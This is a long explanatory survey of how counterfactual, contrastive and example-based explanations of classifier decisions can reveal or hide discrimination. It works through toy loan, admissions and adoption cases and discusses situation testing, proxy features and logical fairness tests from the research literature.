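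A serious argument for recourse is that people need to plan their lives, and someone who knows how to get a loan next year has more control than someone who knows only that the bank was unfair. Wachter and colleagues worried that a single counterfactual might name a fact that the person can't change and leave out one that she can. But *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the features one must vary to contest a decision, such as race, gender and age, tend to be the ones that people can't easily change, so one counterfactual can't be expected both to advise someone and to help her contest the decision.

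*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a 65-year-old who is refused a loan. In the closest counterfactual, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant were five to ten years younger. In the actionable one, it would have approved the loan if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Age carried the most weight, so the actionable explanation hides the main reason. It also makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. The paper compares the bank to a landlord who used flammable materials against the regulations and, after a fire, tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed fountains.

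They prefer explanations that aim at understanding and give the core reasons for a decision. Such explanations would help in their example, but it can be hard to say which reason is the main one. The toy bank refused the loan because of the applicant's sex and income together. An auditor only needs to establish whether sex was one of the reasons, not which reason mattered more.

Scott can't act on any of the reasons for his rejection, because he can't change where he comes from or become a first-time applicant again. A counterfactual search restricted to his other features would find nothing. If the search was exhaustive, its failure proves that facts outside the applicant's control guaranteed the decision. An auditor should therefore ask providers to report failed searches and which features they fixed. A failure proves less if the software searches only among real people in the training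 data, as one of the tools in *From Explaining to Enabling* does, because the data may contain too few people who share the applicant's fixed features.

### Asking for every counterfactual, or several

The most thorough remedy is to ask for all the minimal changes, which is practical for a single decision tree with yes-or-no features. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a computer can list them in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree, which is not true of sufficient reasons. Each minimal change corresponds to at least one endpoint with a different decision, so there can't be more minimal changes than endpoints.

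Listing counterfactuals is harder for larger models. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* tried to list only the closest counterfactuals, those that changed the fewest features, for each of 3,755 tree-ensemble predictions. The search reached its five-minute limit in 428 cases. In the rest, it found between 1 and 17,697 counterfactuals per prediction, with a median of 19, counting different values of the same feature separately. No applicant would read thousands of these, though a computer could check them for a protected feature. Even a complete list of the closest counterfactuals can miss something, as it would for the applicant who failed the exam.

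Wachter and colleagues suggest a smaller request, a diverse set of counterfactuals. Their search already produces one, because different random starting points can lead to different answers. Such a set gives the applicant more options and makes it harder to build a misleading story around a single counterfactual. But a diverse set can still be incomplete. If the software holds sex and race fixed, even 50 diverse counterfactuals will leave them out. The provider also still chooses which to show, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's will pick the one that suits it best.

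### Testing the protected features directly

An auditor who can have the model run on chosen cases doesn't need to wait for a counterfactual search to find a protected feature by chance. In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders avoid plausible and actionable counterfactuals because these can conceal bias. They want to find explanations such as "Change your native language to English", even though these are useless as advice.

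One method searches for counterfactuals that change only protected features. In a test on a model that predicts whether young offenders in Catalonia will reoffend, 25% of the foreigners predicted to reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been local. No local would have got a better prediction by being foreign. The decision about each foreigner in that 25% was biased, even if other counterfactuals were also true of them.

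This test takes little computation for one feature, and the provider's choice of distance can't affect it. With several features, the auditor also has to test combinations, as Bob's admission showed, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that the number of counterfactuals needed grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no features would require 1,023 reruns for each person, which a computer can do easily, but the results would be too long to put in a letter.

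The direct test also misses cases like Anna's, where changing only her sex leaves her rejected. To catch such a case, an auditor would have to add the certificate to her file and then change her sex. An auditor could easily think of this with three features, but with 30 would need to search systematically for changes that make sex decisive.

### "Fair and adequate" explanations

Asher and colleagues propose a standard for the set of counterfactuals that a person should receive, based on what puzzled her about the decision. If she was mistaken about something in her file, one counterfactual must correct the mistake. If she didn't know that a feature mattered, one must show that it did. The set must also expose every prejudicial factor that affects her, by including a counterfactual in which she has the favoured trait and gets the better outcome. Asher and colleagues call an explanation *fair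 and adequate* if it meets all three requirements within a chosen distance of the real case.

Under this standard the bank could still mention €100,000, but it would also have to say that it would have lent to a man earning €50,000. Anna's employer would have to include the counterfactual in which she has a certificate and is a man, so the standard can detect what the direct test misses. Because Asher and colleagues allow prejudicial factors that are not features of the model, the standard can in principle also cover a proxy, if someone has identified the combination of features that picks out the group.

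The standard also has drawbacks. Someone must list the prejudicial factors and choose the distance, and a bank could exclude a change of sex by counting it as too large to fall within that distance. Finding the right set can also take a lot of computation, especially when the applicant has to extract it from an unwilling provider one question at a time.

The formal version also has a loophole. For each prejudicial factor, it requires a counterfactual that reverses the decision and gives the person the favoured trait, but with yes-or-no features it doesn't require every part of the change to be necessary. The bank could comply by saying that it would have lent to a man on €100,000, which is true but hides the fact that either change alone would have been enough. The same wording from a bank that ignores sex would wrongly suggest that sex mattered.

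Requiring minimal changes closes the loophole. For each protected feature, an auditor could ask the provider either to give a minimal change that includes it or to certify that none exists. A correct answer shows whether the feature appears in any sufficient reason for the decision, by the rule that links minimal changes to sufficient reasons. The provider can give a minimal change without revealing the rest of the model. The auditor can check it by making the change and then undoing its parts, alone and in combination. A certificate that no such change exists is harder to check because it covers every possible change, and the provider may be unable to compute it for a large model.

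## Contrastive and example-based explanations

A counterfactual explanation compares an applicant with an altered version of herself. Contrastive and example-based explanations often compare her with other people, such as someone the bank approved or a few similar past applicants. What she can learn about discrimination then depends on who those people are, and whoever provides the explanation usually picks them.

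### What the two cases share

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains the difference if Jones didn't have syphilis, but not if he did, even though it caused Smith's paresis in both cases. Lipton concludes that an answer to "why this rather than that?" should cite a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. In Miller's everyday example, being hot explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

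The toy bank refuses only women with an income of €50,000. If it compares one of them with an approved woman whose income is €100,000, income is the only difference, so a correct contrastive explanation can't mention sex. If the bank compares her with a man on €50,000, sex is the only difference, so a correct explanation has to mention it. If it compares her with a man on €100,000, both income and sex differ, and the bank can choose which to cite. Lipton notes that real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and leaves open what an explanation must include when they differ in several.

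The same thing happens with any classifier. As with a counterfactual, the approved person must lack at least one fact from every sufficient reason for the refusal. A contrastive explanation cites only the facts from those reasons that the approved person lacks. At the toy bank, the only sufficient reason includes both the applicant's sex and her income. The explanation omits her sex if it compares her with an approved woman, and her income if it compares her with an approved man on the same income.

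Contrastive questions are easier to answer than a request for all the causes because the answer can leave out whatever the two cases share. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap", because the cited difference is enough to account for the outcome once we take the shared background for granted. That background includes every similarity between the cases, even ones the person asking doesn't know about. This is convenient for someone asking why a car is belching smoke rather than running normally. But a rejected applicant who compares herself with an approved woman takes her own sex for granted without knowing that it affected the decision.

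*Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates Lipton's condition into a formal logic, in which anything that helps explain both sides of the contrast is irrelevant to the difference between them. Software that followed this rule would, by design, leave the applicant's sex out of its explanations whenever the bank compared her with another woman.

### Another outcome or another person

A contrastive question can compare two outcomes for one person, as in "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", or two people, as in "Why did you refuse me and approve him?"

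A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant why they got one outcome rather than another. When there are three or more possible outcomes, the provider can choose which one to use as the contrast. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than €30,000. Of the rest, it gives a cheap loan to all men and to women who earn at least €60,000, and an expensive loan to the other women. A woman who earns €40,000 gets the expensive loan. If the lender explains why it offered her that loan rather than nothing, it will say that she earns at least €30,000, and her sex won't come up. Her sex is relevant only to why she got the expensive loan rather than the cheap one. The philosopher Gijsbers argues that any actual explanation covers only a limited set of contrasts. An auditor should therefore check that the explanation covers the contrast with the outcome the applicant wanted.

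In Lipton's view, a question about two people is often a substitute for a question about one. We would like to know what would have been different about Smith if he had not fallen ill, but we can't observe that, so we look at Jones, who did not fall ill. The approved man on €50,000 is a perfect substitute for the applicant had she been a man. The approved woman on €100,000 is a substitute for the applicant with a higher income, so we can't learn from her how the bank would have treated the applicant as a man.

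### Comparators in discrimination claims

In discrimination law, the other person is called the *comparator*. The comparator can be real or hypothetical but must be in a comparable situation. According to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, the two situations must be similar enough but need not be identical, and deciding which similarities count is at the core of the assessment. According to another set of ERA slides, the comparison ignores the protected trait, and the comparator can be someone from the past.

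A woman who claims sex discrimination needs a comparison with a man who resembles her in every other relevant way. If she asks the provider only for "a comparable applicant", it could describe a woman who was approved. That explanation would be truthful but would not give her a useful comparator.

Sometimes the provider does compare her with a man. *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law*, a chapter of a handbook by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Council of Europe, describes a woman who applies for a job and learns only that she is "less qualified" than the man who got it. The employer cites qualifications, which are a lawful reason, but the candidates also differ in sex. Even if she is less qualified, she can't tell whether the employer would have hired a man with her qualifications.

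### Situation testing

Investigators can also create comparators. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a study of race and sex discrimination in which testers bargained for new cars. The testers were all aged 28 to 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known study in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

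*Situation testing* is a legal tool of this kind, and a version for past decisions was first published in 2011. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes how that version handles a woman's complaint against a bank. It finds the women and the men in the bank's data who are most like her, perhaps 15 of each, and compares how often the bank refused each group. It measures likeness by averaging the differences in all the unprotected features. The difference in a numerical feature is divided by that feature's range, and any difference in a categorical feature counts as 1.

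Alvarez and Ruggieri object that men with her salary may not be fair comparators. If being a woman has held her salary down, a man with the same salary has had an easier path to it. Their version therefore looks for men who resemble the man she might have been:

1. Experts and other interested parties agree on a causal model, which is a set of equations for how gender affects the other features.
2. The method works out which part of the woman's salary and bank balance the equations leave unexplained. This part is particular to her.
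3. It changes her gender to male and recalculates her salary and balance, keeping the part that is particular to her.
4. It finds the women most like her and the men most like this hypothetical man.
5. It subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. A positive result indicates potential discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether the difference is statistically significant.

In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 becomes a man with a salary of $50,796 and a larger bank balance.

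They tested both versions on 5,000 invented loan applicants and on 21,790 real law school applicants. The loan data included a penalty that lowered women's salaries by $15,000 on average. The invented bank used only salary and balance, and the invented admissions rule used only grades and test scores. The table shows how many cases of potential discrimination each version found with groups of 15.

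| Data and protected feature | People tested | Original version | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, gender | 1,712 women | 55 | 288 |
| Law school, race | About 3,500 non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Law school, gender | About 9,500 women | 77 | 78 |

None of these decisions is biased in the sense used so far, because neither rule uses gender or race. The counterfactual version of the test flagged 233 women whom the original version did not. On average, the bank had refused 92% of the women most like them and 99% of the men most like them, but only 5% of the men most like their hypothetical male versions. The bank therefore treated men with the same finances no better than these women. The test detected that women had worse finances and that the bank's rule passed this disadvantage on, which may be indirect discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that they are looking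 for this effect, and that the bank could still justify its use of income.

The original version compares women with men who have similar finances, so its 55 loan cases need another explanation, probably imperfect matching near the cut-off. In these cases, the men earned $96,182 on average and the women $94,372, and the bank refused 15% of the men and 59% of the women. An auditor who took these results as proof that the bank used gender would be wrong.

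The counterfactual version also depends heavily on its causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that such a model has no ground truth and that people may reasonably propose several. They also concede that testing for indirect discrimination this way can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because it starts from the suspicion that gender affects the other features.

Their results for non-white women show that the choice of comparator matters here too. When they tested for race and gender separately, they found potential discrimination on both grounds for only 8 women. When they treated being a non-white woman as a single protected feature, they found potential discrimination for 130. Similarly, in the case of Bob's admission, changing his sex and hometown one at a time missed the bias.

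### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Kohler-Hausmann argues that it is a mistake to think of changing someone's race and leaving everything else the same. She holds that race is a social category, not a physical trait, and that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created it and still maintain it. Changing a person's race therefore changes what other facts about them mean. For example, if a researcher gives a Black and a white candidate the same high school diploma, an employer may read the two diplomas differently, because segregation and neglect have left many Black schools worse off. To make the candidates equal, the researcher would need to know how race affects every credential and choose credentials that cancel out those effects.

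Kohler-Hausmann still thinks that audit studies such as the résumé study can provide evidence of discrimination. But she thinks they do so because we already know what racial categories are and believe employers should treat these candidates alike, not because the studies isolate an effect of race. An employer who disliked freckles would also treat otherwise similar people differently, but few would consider this the same kind of wrong. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes the point by noting that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, rather than Katie with Claire, because of what the names Greg and Jamal mean in American society.

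Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem using the example of Nora, a woman who is refused admission. To judge whether she would have been admitted "if she had not been Latina", we have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a biological attribute, a view they reject. They add that many possible Noras are not Latina, and that the answer may depend on which one we consider most similar to the real Nora. They want anyone who uses such counterfactuals to state what they take race to be, why they keep the other facts fixed, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

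Mossé and colleagues summarise three earlier replies, in which the cause of worse treatment is other people's perception of race, one of the things that make up race, or a signal of race such as a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the first as the predominant view among researchers on causal inference. They warn that if an effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment, studies of that effect could establish or discredit claims in court.

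Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that their method changes salary and savings along with gender, so it doesn't leave everything else the same. However, the second part of the essay in Phenomenal World (2019) objects that a related method still switches race between white and Black at the top of a causal diagram and follows the effects down. Letting more features change doesn't answer someone who thinks race can't be a separate item in the diagram.

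Mossé and colleagues answer more directly the objection that race can't be a cause. They imagine a bird that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, "because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are both correct explanations, and nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. They suggest that race is related in this way to ancestry, appearance, social position and other attributes. On this view, changing someone's race means changing enough of these attributes. The researcher has to say which attributes make up race, and others can dispute the choice. This seems a good reply to the objection, but it leaves open which attributes an auditor should change.

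The objection doesn't undermine the basic test for a classifier with an input for race or sex. Whatever race is, the input is an entry in a file, and an auditor can change it and rerun the program. The objection matters more for interpreting the result. If the decision stays the same, other entries may still reflect much of what race means in that society. If it changes, Kohler-Hausmann would say we still need a moral argument to call it discrimination. She cites an expert's estimate, from the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than a 95% chance if it had treated him as African-American. Even if the estimate is correct, she argues, it doesn't settle whether Harvard wronged him.

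### Neighbours, prototypes and influential cases

An example-based explanation leaves even more for the reader to work out, because it shows cases without identifying which facts about them mattered. Researchers have tested in experiments whether readers react differently to examples than to stated reasons.

The simplest example-based explanation shows the applicant's *nearest neighbours*. The software measures the distance between her file and every past file, then returns the closest few with their decisions. If the classifier decides by a majority vote of the nearest neighbours, they are the basis of the decision. For any other classifier they are only illustrations. The applicant has to guess the rule from what the refused neighbours have in common and how the approved ones differ. Kasirzadeh and Smart note that explanations by example or prototype depend on a notion of similarity that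 somebody has to choose.

*Prototypes* are a few typical cases that stand for a whole group, such as everyone the bank refused. One method, MMD-critic, adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the case that makes the set of prototypes most closely resemble the group. It then looks for *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, it calculates for each case

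average similarity to the whole group − average similarity to the prototypes

and picks cases where the result is furthest from zero, while avoiding cases that are too alike.

Suppose a bank refused 90 people with very low incomes and 10 women with middle incomes. The method might choose someone with a very low income as the prototype and one of the ten women as a criticism. A reader who saw only the prototype would conclude that the bank refuses poor people. The criticism would show that low income doesn't explain every refusal, but the reader would still have to find out whether the reason was the woman's sex, her debts or something else. An auditor who receives prototypes should therefore ask for the criticisms too.

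*Influential training cases* are the past cases that did most to shape the model's output for this applicant. The exact way to find them is to remove one training case, retrain the model, see how much the output changes, and repeat this for every case. As this usually takes too long, software often estimates the effect with an *influence function*:

change in error on the applicant ≈ (1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹h

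The number of training cases is n, and error is measured as if the model's actual decision were the right answer. The vector g describes how the error on the applicant would change with small changes to the model's weights, and h describes the same for the error on the training case. The matrix H describes how the average training error curves around the current weights. A large positive result means that the model would support its decision less strongly if it had been trained without that case. The estimate can be inaccurate for deep neural networks.

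Influential cases can lead an auditor back to the old loan files, unlike explanations that use only inputs and outputs. If the most influential cases behind a woman's refusal are women whom one loan officer turned down, the auditor has good reason to investigate that officer's decisions. But this doesn't show that the model learned to use sex from those cases, since the same women may also have had low incomes. And if the model learned a pattern from hundreds of similar refusals, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so none may look influential.

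### Three neighbours and a matched pair

A reasonable choice of distance can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank approves men who earn at least €40,000 and women who earn at least €60,000, and ignores how long they have been in their jobs. It refuses Clara and explains the decision by showing her the three nearest neighbours.

The distance between two applicants is the difference in their incomes divided by €100,000, plus the difference in their years in the job divided by 20. The bank also adds 1 if they differ in sex. The last two columns show each applicant's distance from Clara with and without the term for sex.

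| Applicant | Sex | Income | Years in job | Decision | Distance with sex | Distance without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Woman | €50,000 | 5 | Refuse | – | – |
| Dora | Woman | €48,000 | 5 | Refuse | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ella | Woman | €52,000 | 7 | Refuse | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fay | Woman | €62,000 | 6 | Approve | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hugo | Man | €50,000 | 5 | Approve | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ivan | Man | €44,000 | 5 | Approve | 1.06 | 0.06 |

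The bank shows Clara the files of Dora, Ella and Fay. All three are real and the software has ranked them correctly. Clara will probably conclude that the bank wants an income somewhere between €52,000 and €62,000, which is true for women. Because all four applicants are women, nothing in the explanation suggests that sex matters.

If the bank leaves sex out of the distance calculation, as situation testing does, Clara's three nearest neighbours are Hugo, Dora and Ivan. Hugo is identical to her except that he is a man, and the bank approved him. It also approved Ivan, who earns less than she does.

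### When an example is proof

Clara and Hugo are a matched pair because their files differ only in sex. The bank approved his and refused hers, which proves that her refusal is a biased decision. The proof needs no further statistics, but it depends on three conditions. The two files must agree on every other input the classifier uses, not just the ones the bank displays. The same version of the classifier must have processed both files. And the classifier must have made both decisions, without random variation or an employee overruling it.

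A matched pair with the same decision proves much less than one with different decisions. Robin and April differed only in their hometowns and the college admitted both, so neither decision was biased, even though the classifier was. A matched pair also can't reveal discrimination through a proxy, because the two people have the same value for the proxy.

Ivan isn't an exact match for Clara, but his case can still provide proof if the auditor also knows that a higher income never counts against anyone at this bank. Since the bank approved Ivan, who earns €44,000 and has been in his job for five years, it would also approve a man who earns €50,000 and has been in his job just as long. That man would differ from Clara only in sex. Some lenders build this rule about income into their models, and the auditor can ask whether this one did.

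Without an exact match or an assumption of this kind, examples are only suggestive. If Hugo had earned €51,000, the bank could have replied that its cut-off was €50,500. Many near matches that all favour men make such a reply less plausible, but the 55 loan cases in Alvarez and Ruggieri's test show that near matches can receive different decisions even when the rule ignores gender. When people make the decisions, even exact matches may be treated differently by chance, which is one reason audit studies send out many résumés.

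Exact matches are rare in real data with many features, and another customer's file is personal information that a bank may refuse to disclose. An auditor who can run the classifier doesn't need a real match like Hugo, because they can change the sex in Clara's file and run the classifier on the result. An auditor without that access should ask for the applicants of the other sex who got the better decision and are nearest to Clara, using a distance that ignores sex. They should also ask for the value of every input in which these applicants differ from Clara.

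## Proxies and features that constrain each other

An auditor can change the sex in Clara's file because a man could have the same income and years in his job. This doesn't work with every feature, because some combinations describe nobody. For example, only women take maternity leave, and only people with jobs can take it. Constraints like these also let a protected trait affect a decision through other features. Even a complete reason, correctly computed from the model's inputs, may then omit the trait.

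### People who cannot exist

Cooper and Bousdira give the example of a program that awards bonuses. Its two inputs are whether the employee is a woman and whether the employee has taken three months' parental leave, which the law in the example allows only women to take. Suppose the program gives a bonus to every man and to no woman, and a woman who has taken the leave complains. To show that the decision was biased, we would normally look for a man with the same leave record who got the bonus. No such man can exist, so there is no witness to the unfairness, even though her sex is the only thing that counted against her.

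If an auditor entered a man on three months' leave, the program might still return an answer, but that answer would have no bearing on real employees. Sonna and Grastien prove that when a feature can reveal a protected one in this way, there are always two models that give the same answer for every real person, though only one is biased by the usual definition. They construct the biased one by taking an unbiased model and reversing its answer for a single impossible person.

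This is why Cooper and Bousdira judge a decision by its reasons rather than by reruns. They change the definition of a sufficient reason in two ways, both from earlier work such as *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024). They consider only possible people when they ask whether a set of facts guarantees the decision. They also discard a reason if another reason applies to all the same people and to others.

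The bonus case shows why the second change matters. Since only women take the leave, "she took the leave" now guarantees the refusal, and so does "she is a woman". The reason about leave sounds harmless, but it applies to only some of the women the program refuses. The second change discards it, which leaves her sex as the only reason. Below, a *fair reason* is one that still counts as a reason after both changes and contains no protected feature.

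### The adoption agency

In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, an adoption agency uses three facts about a couple and a child: whether the first parent is of the child's race, whether the second parent is, and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. Only the third fact is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. Cooper and Bousdira assume for this example that the agency may legitimately prefer parents of the child's race.

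The agency approves a couple if both parents are of the child's race, or if neither is but they are of the same race as each other. If two of the three pairs among the parents and child share a race, the third pair must too, because all three people are then of the same race. Only five of the eight combinations of matching and non-matching pairs are therefore possible.

| First parent is of child's race | Second parent is of child's race | Parents are of the same race | Decision |
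|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | No | Refuse |

The last two columns match exactly, so the agency's rule is equivalent to "the parents are of the same race".

If we ignore the constraint, the complete reason for the first family's approval is that both parents are of the child's race. This reason contains no protected feature. If we apply the constraint, "the parents are of the same race" also guarantees approval, and it applies to the second family too. We therefore discard the narrower reason, leaving only the protected feature.

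The couple in the third row have more cause to complain, and the usual checks would miss the problem here too. If an auditor changed "parents are of the same race" to "yes" and reran the rule, it would still refuse them, but the family it was given could not exist. If we ignore the constraint, one sufficient reason for the refusal is that the first parent is of the child's race and the second is not. Under Darwiche and Hirth's first test, this reason is enough to clear the decision of bias. With the constraint, the only sufficient reason left is that the parents are of different races.

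The auditor could still catch the agency by testing the family in the second row. Changing the parents' races from "same" to "different" produces the family in the last row. That family is possible, and the decision changes from approval to refusal.

### Fair rules that look unfair

Ignoring constraints can also make a fair decision look unfair. Suppose a program offers a free training course to anyone who is not employed and not on maternity leave. Nobody without a job can be on maternity leave, so "not employed" is enough to explain each offer. If we ignore that constraint, the explanation also includes maternity leave, a protected feature.

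Ordinary data preparation can cause the same problem. Engineers often split a category such as sex into separate yes-or-no columns, here "male" and "female". Cooper and Bousdira imagine a trained model that gives a bonus to anyone who is male and met their goals, or female and met their goals. If every employee is one or the other, as the example assumes, the model rewards everyone who met their goals. But an auditor who changes only the "male" column for a successful man creates an employee who is neither male nor female and gets no bonus, which wrongly looks like proof of bias. The auditor should have changed both columns together.

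### Three tests for a classifier

Cooper and Bousdira compare three definitions of a fair classifier, each of which must hold for every possible person:

- **No change:** people with the same unprotected features get the same decision, whatever their protected features.
- **At least one fair reason:** every decision has a fair reason.
- **Only fair reasons:** no decision has a reason that contains a protected feature.

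A classifier that has only fair reasons always passes the other two tests, and one that has at least one fair reason for every decision always passes the no-change test. The table shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

| Rule | No change | At least one fair reason | Only fair reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve couples of the same race (the agency's rule, simplified) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Let employees work from home if they took parental leave, except part-timers who took it both before and after the birth | Pass | Fail | Fail |
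| Approve couples if both parents are of the child's race | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Approve couples if at least one parent is of the child's race | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The rule about working from home doesn't mention sex, so changing someone's sex can't alter the decision. But in the example, women who take parental leave must take it both before and after the birth, while part-time men cannot take both. As a result, no part-time woman can work from home, but a part-time man can if he took either kind of leave. If a part-time woman took both, the explanation for her refusal would be that she works part-time and took leave before and after the birth. That is the complete reason in terms of the features the model uses, but it doesn't show that the company refuses all part-time women.

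Under the third rule, the agency refuses every mixed-race couple, but each refusal also has a fair reason, which is that a particular parent is not of the child's race. Cooper and Bousdira recommend looking for at least one fair reason, though they accept that this may not be strict enough here, especially since the agency could use the fourth rule instead.

A perfect proxy exposes a bigger weakness in their recommendation. Suppose all the women at a company, and none of the men, belong to a pension scheme. A classifier that rejects every member of the scheme rejects every woman. Each rejection still has a fair reason, membership of the scheme. This reason applies to exactly the same people as "she is a woman", so neither is discarded. This classifier fails the stricter test, which allows only fair reasons. But Cooper and Bousdira point out that some constraints are so strong that only trivial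 classifiers, which treat everyone alike, could pass this test.

The three tests give the same result when no constraint links a protected feature to an unprotected one. Constraints among the protected features, such as the one between the "male" and "female" columns, don't affect this, and neither do constraints among the unprotected features.

The no-change test is the easiest to compute. An auditor can prove that a classifier fails it just by producing two possible people who have the same unprotected features but get different decisions. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs like this form a class called coNP. The no-change test is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. No known algorithm is fast in every case, but if the auditor can write the model and the constraints as logical formulas, one run of a standard solver can determine whether the classifier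 passes.

The other two tests must also compare reasons with one another, which adds layers of "for every" and "there is" to the problem. Computer scientists rank such problems in the polynomial hierarchy, with coNP at its first level. Cooper and Bousdira show that testing for only fair reasons is no harder than the third level (Π₃ᵖ), and that testing for at least one fair reason is no harder than the fourth (Π₄ᵖ). Both tests may turn out to be easier. When no constraint links protected and unprotected features, all three tests are coNP-complete. Cooper and Bousdira concede that when such constraints exist, the complexity makes their definitions difficult to apply.

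### Reasons that fit only one group

Sonna and Grastien treat proxies in individual decisions more strictly. They start from *background knowledge*, a set of constraints that real people satisfy. A reason is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it doesn't include the protected feature but every real person it applies to has the same value for that feature. A decision is biased in this extended sense if each of its reasons either includes the protected feature or is a factor of proxy discrimination. Membership of the women's pension scheme would be such a factor, so this definition covers the perfect proxy.

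In Sonna and Grastien's case study, a small neural network trained on German credit data classified Yahya, the single man who wants to buy a car, as a good risk. The explanation for this decision also mentions his age, his savings and the length of his last credit. It fits only men in the data, so they conclude that the decision is biased. Strictly, their definition requires every reason for the decision to fit only men, and they give only one reason.

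The conclusion also depends on one dataset having no single women who borrow money for cars, though such women exist elsewhere. The background knowledge rules them out, yet the paper's appendix explains a decision about one, Hawa. One real applicant like her would be enough for the method to stop finding discrimination in Yahya's explanation. The method therefore can't detect the many proxies that match a trait often but not always.

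Sonna and Grastien then ask whether the decision about Yahya is unfair, which they treat as a separate question. They suggest that the same underlying "aptitude" may show up differently in men and women. In their analysis, age, savings and length of credit mean the same for both sexes, but marital status and the purpose of the loan may not. They find a female counterpart to the reason for Yahya's classification, since the network also classifies a woman as a good risk if she matches him on age, savings and length of credit and is not single. They conclude that the decision about Yahya is biased but fair.

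Asking how the model treats equally suitable women is sensible, but the answer depends on how someone pairs the reasons for men with those for women. The paper also gives no independent evidence that these women are as creditworthy as single men who want cars.

### Discrimination that a new model introduces

Logical methods need constraints that always hold, whereas causal methods can also handle correlations. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) distinguish three kinds of discrimination by how features influence decisions. *Direct discrimination* occurs when changing the protected feature alone changes the outcome and the law forbids that influence. *Indirect discrimination*, in their terms, occurs when the outcome depends on another feature, and the law has not accepted that feature's relationship with the protected one.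 *Induced discrimination* occurs when a new model replaces an earlier decision process and changes the influence of a feature associated with the protected feature.

Their main example of induced discrimination is a model of loan interest rates. Suppose loan officers ignore postcodes and, for applicants on an average salary, charge white applicants 9% and others 11%. Half the applicants are white. Rich postcodes are home to 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the others, and salary is unrelated to race or postcode. The bank deletes race from its records and trains a model to predict the officers' rates. For someone on an average salary, the best prediction is 9.4% in a rich postcode and 10.6% in a poor one.

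A complete explanation of the new model would correctly cite salary and postcode, but it would not reveal that postcode matters only because it stands in for race. An auditor could discover this by training a second model that includes race and seeing that postcode no longer has any effect. Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a similar test, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). The test compares two models and treats any variable whose coefficient shifts between them as possibly contributing to unfair discrimination.

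Such comparisons can mislead when two features carry the same information. Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that ridge regression, a common method, may then split the weight equally between them. Each feature looks like a proxy for the other, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which one is the proxy.

To prevent induced discrimination, Grabowicz and colleagues train the model with race included and then average its output over the racial mix of the population. In the loan example, everyone on an average salary would pay 10%, wherever they live. In their experiments on artificial data, deleting the protected feature gave a correlated feature more influence as the correlation grew. The averaging method kept the correlated feature's influence close to its original level.

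This approach handles the imperfect proxies that Sonna and Grastien's definition misses, but it requires data on the protected trait and a good model of the old decisions. It also still involves impossible people, since averaging over both sexes for a woman on maternity leave requires the model's output for a man on maternity leave.

Averaging also leaves older forms of proxy discrimination in place. Suppose the loan officers had never looked at race but had charged more in poor postcodes in order to charge non-white applicants more. Race would have no separate influence for the method to remove, so postcode would keep its full effect. Grabowicz and colleagues' definitions would count this as indirect discrimination unless the law had accepted the use of postcodes, which they say is decided case by case.

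### Who decides what counts as a proxy

All these methods need someone to choose which features to protect. If the adoption agency also had to ignore whether the parents share the child's race, even the rule that passed all three tests would fail. Cooper and Bousdira think it natural to protect "on maternity leave" along with sex, but not "in employment", although a constraint links the two. One option is to draw a causal graph and protect everything that the protected trait affects. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that such causal tests need a valid graph.

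Even a correct graph would not show which effects are acceptable. Women who applied for graduate study at Berkeley tended to choose departments with lower admission rates. Gender influenced their choice of department, but Grabowicz and colleagues report that the admissions process was judged legal. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test used to predict sickle cell anaemia. The result is associated with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when it is so directly relevant to the disease.

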